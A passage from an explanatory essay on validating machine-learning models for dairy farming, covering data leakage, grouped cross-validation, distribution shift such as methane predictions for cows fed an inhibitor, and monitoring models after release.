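The label-shuffling check detects any predictive signal, not leakage in particular. In simulations with a real signal and no leakage, its quick version gave a significant result 84% of the time. With neither signal nor leakage, it did so 7.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The default version refits the model for every shuffle, which corrects the false-alarm rate but takes far longer. The feature check, by contrast, can miss leaks. At its strict threshold, it found only one of four kinds of planted leak.

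An example with real data used gene activity to predict three-year survival in ovarian cancer, with 2,015 samples from 14 studies. The careful analysis had an AUC of 0.610 and the deliberately leaky one 0.810. Intermediate versions split this gap of 0.200 into three parts:

- 0.072 from dropping a step that kept only 100 genes
- 0.035 from using random folds instead of holding out whole studies
- 0.093 from adding three leaked features

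The first part of the gap comes from the step making the careful model worse, not from leakage. Blaming leakage for the whole gap would overstate its effect by more than half.

The output also needs interpretation. One planted feature, the outcome with noise added, scored 0.54, well below the threshold of 0.9, though a joint test of all the features did find a problem. In the careful analysis, the folds matched the studies perfectly, as they should when whole studies are held out, but this could look alarming. The package also depends on the group column the analyst supplies, so it can't warn about half-sisters in different folds if the data don't list the bulls.

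### How common weak validation is

Wilson and colleagues reviewed 119 studies, published from 2013 to 2024, that used motion sensors to classify animal behaviour. Of these, 56 tested their models only on random splits, 23 held out whole individuals, 12 combined a random split with an independent test, and 22 did not report how they split the data. The share using random splits rose from 40% in 2013–2018 to 50% in 2019–2024.

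Only 25 studies met the reviewers' full standard, which also covers tuning. The other 94 (79%) could not have revealed overfitting, though their results are not necessarily wrong. Three earlier papers from the reviewers' own group had each reported 99% accuracy, but a reanalysis with independent test data put it at about 50%. The review left out livestock, so its percentages may not apply to dairy sensors.

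Leakage is also common in other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. Among the reviews it cites, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. The list can't give an overall rate because it includes only reviews that found problems. In the civil war studies, correcting the errors removed the advantage of complex models over ordinary logistic regression.

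### An abstract, line by line

The abstract below is invented. Each sentence is followed by what a careful reader should make of it.

1. "We fitted neck collars to 40 cows on two farms, eight of them lame, for ten days." The study has 40 independent cows, but only eight lame ones. Even if the model detected seven of those eight, the 95% interval for recall would run from 53% to 98%. The reader should ask how many lame cows each farm had, because if all eight lived on one farm, the model may be detecting that farm.

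2. "We cut the signal into 12,000 ten-second windows and kept the 30 of 300 features that differed most between lame and healthy cows." Each cow supplied about 300 windows, so there are far fewer than 12,000 independent cases. The selection used the lameness labels of every cow, including those in the test folds.

3. "We compared five algorithms using ten-fold cross-validation." The sentence doesn't say what each fold contains. If the folds are random, each test window has about 270 windows from the same cow in its training data. Her label is the same in all of them.

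4. "The best, a random forest, had an accuracy of 96% (95% confidence interval 95.6% to 96.4%)." Calling every cow healthy would already be right 80% of the time. The score is also the best of five on the same folds, so it is probably a little too high. The interval is what the usual formula gives for 12,000 independent windows, so the researchers evidently counted windows. Counting 40 cows would give a margin of about 6 percentage points instead of 0.4.

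5. "The model can detect lame cows on commercial farms." This claim is about new cows on new farms, but the test may have covered only cows whose lameness status was already in the training data. Holding out one cow at a time would support a claim about other cows on these two farms. A claim about commercial farms needs tests on farms that the model has not seen, and this dataset allows only two.

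## What no split of the existing data can show

A grouped split can test a model only on the farms, seasons and instruments already in the dataset. Even with a sound leave-one-farm-out score for its ketone model, a company that applies the model to new farms has to assume that they resemble the 12 in the dataset and that the link between milk and ketones will stay the same. An analyst can test some of these assumptions with a little new data, but not by rearranging the 1,200 records.

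### Which farms agree to take part

Leave-one-farm-out estimates the average error on farms like those in the study. That equals the average error on future farms only if the study farms are, in effect, a random sample of future farms. Suppose 30% of farms would agree to join a study, and the model's mean squared error is 6 on those farms and 9 on the rest. The average over all farms is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1, but leave-one-farm-out gives about 6 whether the study has 12 farms or 1,200, and recruiting more volunteers only narrows the interval around that estimate.

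Even when farms are invited at random, those that take part may not be representative, because farmers can refuse. *Application of Epidemiological Methods in a Large-Scale Cross-Sectional Study* (Merle, Hoedemaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 765 German dairy herds. The organisers randomly selected 1,250 farms in each of three regions, five times as many as they needed, but still had to draw more addresses because few farmers agreed and some of the selected farms kept no dairy cows.

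Farmers who agree to join a study may differ from those who refuse, but the direction of the bias is often unclear. *Farm-Level Risk Factors for Lameness in 659 German Dairy Herds* points out that proactive farmers with healthy herds may have been keener to join, but so may farmers who were worried about their herds and wanted help. Many studies don't start from a random list of farms. For *A Cross-Sectional Study Into the Prevalence of Dairy Cattle Lameness*, researchers found farms through three veterinary practices and a consultant, and 61 of the 124 farmers they phoned took part. They left out organic farms, farms with milking robots and farms with fewer than 50 cows, so no split of the data could test a model on those kinds of farms.

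Analysts can correct for measurable differences, such as herd size, by weighting the farms' scores to match the region, but they can't do this for a farmer's enthusiasm, which no register records.

### Conditions that every farm shares

Rotating the test farm can only reveal the effects of things that differ between farms. If one laboratory analysed all the milk on one spectrometer, all the training and test data come from the same instrument. Suppose another laboratory's instrument would shift every ketone prediction by 2 units. In the earlier four-part example, the error on a new farm would rise from 7 to 7 + 2² = 11 and R² would fall from 0.3 to −0.1, but the leave-one-farm-out R² would still be 0.3.

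In the methane data of Coppa and colleagues, all 129 cows were Holsteins on two research farms, and the same two GreenFeed units measured their methane in all three experiments. Holding out one farm would test the model on other cows and diets, but not on another breed or gas analyser.

The people who assign the labels can also be the same throughout a dataset. In the English and Welsh lameness study, one trained researcher took all the measurements. This makes the farms comparable, but a model trained on those scores would learn that researcher's judgement of lameness. The German survey used many veterinarians and repeatedly checked their agreement. In one session, 16 of them each assessed 60 cows and 14 calves. With data from several observers, an analyst can hold out one observer's farms, but the test data then differ from the training data in both observer and farms.

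Shulman's drone audit, though not about farming, has the same limitation. The split put each flight entirely in the training set or the test set, but flights in both sets could repeat the same manoeuvre at the same speed, and all of them used the same type of drone. The score therefore applies to new flights similar to those in the training data.

Seasons are an intermediate case. The dataset has three, and they count as only three units for any claim about future years, even though each holds 400 records. If the next season were a random draw from the same population, the model's score on it would have only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the three existing scores. Consecutive seasons may also resemble each other more than they resemble a season ten years later. Recording more cows in the same three seasons would not fix either problem.

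Some shared conditions are easy to vary without recruiting any farms. The company could send 50 stored milk samples to a second laboratory and compare the two sets of predictions, or ask a second person to score the same cows. Where that isn't possible, the model's report should list the conditions that never varied, so that a buyer with a different instrument or breed knows nobody has tested the model on it.

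### Three kinds of change

Statisticians describe a population by the joint distribution of inputs x and outcome y, which they can write as

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(x) describes how common each set of inputs is, and P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is given those inputs. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses the standard names for three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, and concept shift is a change in P(y | x).

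An invented example shows how differently these affect a model. Suppose a milk marker is either high or low. Among 1,000 cows in the training data, 100 have ketosis, and the marker is high in 80 of these and in 90 of the 900 healthy cows. The model therefore gives cows with a high marker a risk of 80/170, or 47%, and the others a risk of 20/830, or 2%. The table shows the results if the model makes the same predictions for three other groups of 1,000 cows.

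| Group | High marker | Sick among these | Low marker | Sick among these | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 170 | 80 (47%) | 830 | 20 (2%) | 0.85 |
| High marker twice as common | 340 | 160 (47%) | 660 | 16 (2%) | 0.85 |
| Ketosis twice as common | 240 | 160 (67%) | 760 | 40 (5%) | 0.85 |
| Marker unrelated to ketosis | 170 | 17 (10%) | 830 | 83 (10%) | 0.50 |

In the second row the predicted risks are still right. In the third row they are too low, although the marker ranks the cows as well as before. An analyst who knows the new disease rate can correct them by multiplying the predicted odds by 2.25, the ratio of the new odds of disease (200 to 800) to the old (100 to 900). In the last row the model is useless, but the number of cows with a high marker and the number of sick cows are the same as in the training data, so only blood tests on individual cows would reveal the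 problem.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, the hardest kind of dataset shift because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. Concept shift also seems to be common in tables of measurements. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) both contrast such tables with photographs. People label the same object the same way in any photograph, so mostly the inputs change. A table usually lacks some variables that affect the outcome, which on a dairy farm might be something in the feed. When these variables change, so does the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome.

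### Methane from cows given an inhibitor

Coppa and colleagues tested a case very close to the last row of the table. The feed additive 3-nitrooxypropanol suppresses methane formation in the cow's rumen but, at the dose they used, barely alters her milk. Equations that predict methane from milk spectra rely on diets that change both methane and milk. The researchers fitted an equation without any cows on the additive, then tested it on 80 records from cows that received the additive.

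| Test records | R² | Average measured methane | Average predicted methane | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows without the inhibitor | 0.52 | 372 g a day | about 381 g | 62 g |
| Cows on the inhibitor | 0.13 | 275 g a day | about 398 g | 140 g |

The equation's average prediction for the cows on the inhibitor was 398 grams, the same as the average for the training cows. The inhibitor had cut methane by 31% in that experiment, and 31% below 398 is 275, so the equation seems to have missed the whole reduction. Compared with the training cows, these cows were also earlier in lactation, when methane is usually lower, so the inhibitor may not explain the entire gap between predicted and measured methane. Subtracting the average error would still leave an error of 67 grams, only slightly less than the standard deviation of 71 grams among these cows, so the equation would still predict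 poorly.

Training on some of the cows given the inhibitor did not solve the problem either. The average error nearly disappeared, but R² was only 0.31 on a test set that mixed cows with and without the inhibitor. Two cows with nearly identical milk can differ in methane by about 120 grams if only one receives the inhibitor, so an equation that uses only milk data has to predict something in between. Coppa and colleagues conclude that cows given the inhibitor need separate models. Recording which cows receive it and using that as an input might also work.

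The failure depends on the dose. In *Enteric methane emissions, rumen fermentation, and milk composition of dairy cows* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave cows 200 milligrams of the inhibitor per kilogram of feed, compared with 60 in the French experiment. Methane fell by 54%, and the concentrations of fat and protein in the milk rose, so at that dose the milk might give some sign of the drop in methane.

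Commercial farms already use the inhibitor under the brand name Bovaer. *Kvægbrugere undgår strengere Bovaer-krav* (Andersen, 2026) reports that 231,417 Danish dairy cows will receive it for 80 days in 2027. According to *Data fra 27.000 køer* (Bang, 2026), researchers found no overall fall in milk production across 73 Danish herds that had used it, although some herds had problems the researchers could not explain. Milk yield would therefore be a poor warning sign.

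Researchers also apply methane equations far beyond the cows used to develop them. *Sequence-based GWAS reveals genes and variants associated with predicted methane emissions* applied several equations to 1.2 million spectra from 359,856 French cows, and one of those equations was developed on only 299 cows. If farms in such a population began to use the inhibitor, the predictions would probably miss most of the reduction in methane, and a scheme that paid farmers for low predicted methane would not reward them for it.

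### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Changes in the inputs are easier to notice. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, propose an area of applicability, the range of inputs for which the cross-validation error should hold on average. On the dairy data, the calculation would go like this:

1. Scale each milk measurement by its training average and standard deviation, then multiply it by its importance in the model.
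2. For a new cow, find the distance to the most similar training record, and divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training records. The result is the dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for every training record, but only compare it with records in other folds.
4. Take the value that 95% of the training records fall below as the threshold. Any new cow above it is outside the area.

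The threshold in step 3 depends on the split. With leave-one-farm-out folds, the analyst compares each cow with cows on other farms, as a cow on a new farm will be compared with the training cows. With random folds, the nearest record is often another sample from the same cow, so the threshold is very low and the area includes only near-copies of the training data.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true values. Inside the area of applicability, the true error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one example with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The disagreement between the trees of the random forest, a common measure of uncertainty, did not follow the true errors.

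These simulations favoured the method because the inputs almost completely determined the outcome. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the inputs predict poorly, as they do for ketones in the running example. They also note that taking the logarithm of an input can change which cows fall outside the area, although it makes no difference to a random forest. They add that a single odd training record can make a new cow seem similar to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting how many training records lie within the threshold distance.

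Nowosad and colleagues recommend withholding predictions outside the area and reporting the score only for cases inside it. The report should also give the share of cows without a prediction, because a good score on 60% of a herd is less useful to a vet than the same score on all of it.

A distance check can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Coppa and colleagues did not calculate a dissimilarity index, but the cows given the inhibitor had milk yields, feed intakes and days since calving within the range of the training cows. The inhibitor barely changed their milk, so most of them would probably have passed the check. The check also can't detect differences in anything that isn't an input, such as who scored the lameness. It can raise false alarms too, because a model may still be right about an unfamiliar cow.

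### Whether a model is ever validated

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no test can settle whether a medical model works, because patients and methods of measurement differ between hospitals and change over time. In one of their examples, a model detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was 0.52 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who had similar characteristics, such as age and sex, and were X-rayed on the same kind of scanner through a similar hospital process. A hospital with different scanning routines could not count on an AUC of 0.78.

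EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a clear example of change over time. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that checked only how well the model ranked patients by risk would not have noticed the overprediction.

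This is a good argument against the label "validated", which Collins and colleagues say people may wrongly read as approval for use. It is a weaker one against acting on test results. No finite set of tests can guarantee how a model will perform next year, but a farmer still has to choose between this model, another one and more blood tests. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, and they call for more such studies.

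Tests are also better at ruling models out than at approving them. A ketone model that fails on farms sharing its laboratory, breed and seasons has little hope where these differ too, so a cheap grouped split can save the cost of an outside test. Each later stage supports a larger commitment:

| Evidence | Decision it can support | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-farm-out | Whether to pay for an outside test | Volunteer farms and shared conditions |
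| Outside test with other instruments and breeds | Whether to sell to farms of those kinds | Farms unlike any tested |
| Blood tests on the buyer's farm | Whether to use the model there | Changes after the tests |
| Regular blood tests during use | Whether to keep, correct or withdraw it | Changes since the latest test |

### Monitoring after release

Many monitoring tools track only the inputs and predictions, because outcomes are expensive or arrive late. These tools cannot detect a change confined to the relation between inputs and outcome. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) derives this limit from the definitions. In tests for *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), such a change affected none of the measures used in place of outcomes.

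*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a change-detecting monitor on ten datasets, using models that make predictions from tables. When the researchers swapped the outcome labels and left the inputs alone, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine datasets the monitor did no better at detecting this than when nothing had changed. When they altered only how common each outcome was, accuracy barely moved, but the monitor detected the change with an AUC of at least 0.92 on seven datasets.

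In another of their experiments, the monitor raised false alarms half the time on datasets whose inputs had changed harmlessly. Requiring a drop in the model's confidence as well reduced this to 17%, and lowered the detection of harmful changes only from 80% to 77%. But the monitor would then miss harmful changes that leave the model confidently wrong.

In the ketosis example, a few blood tests can detect a change in how the marker relates to the disease, which the inputs alone can't show. A vet could test ten cows with a high marker and flag a problem if no more than one is sick. That result would occur about 2% of the time if the marker still works, and about 74% of the time if it has become unrelated to ketosis.

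Testing only the cows that the model flags would miss a rise in disease among cows with a low marker. If their rate rose from 2% to 10%, the vet would need to test about 50 of them to have a 75% chance of noticing the rise, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. The vet should therefore test some cows chosen at random from the whole herd. The company should also spread its tests over many farms, since a change on one farm is weak evidence of a change on others.

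Using a model can also distort the data used to monitor it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat the patients a model identifies as high-risk, some of the predicted events never happen, and the model then appears to overestimate risk. If a model estimates a cow's current ketone concentration, the vet can avoid this problem by taking blood before treating the cow. A model that forecasts next month's disease is harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened to the treated cows without treatment.

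Finally, some changes are known in advance, so the company doesn't need to detect them. Its monitoring plan can require new measurements whenever a farm changes its spectrometer, breed or feed additives. A Danish farmer will know the day the inhibitor enters the feed, and can stop relying on methane predictions from milk that day.
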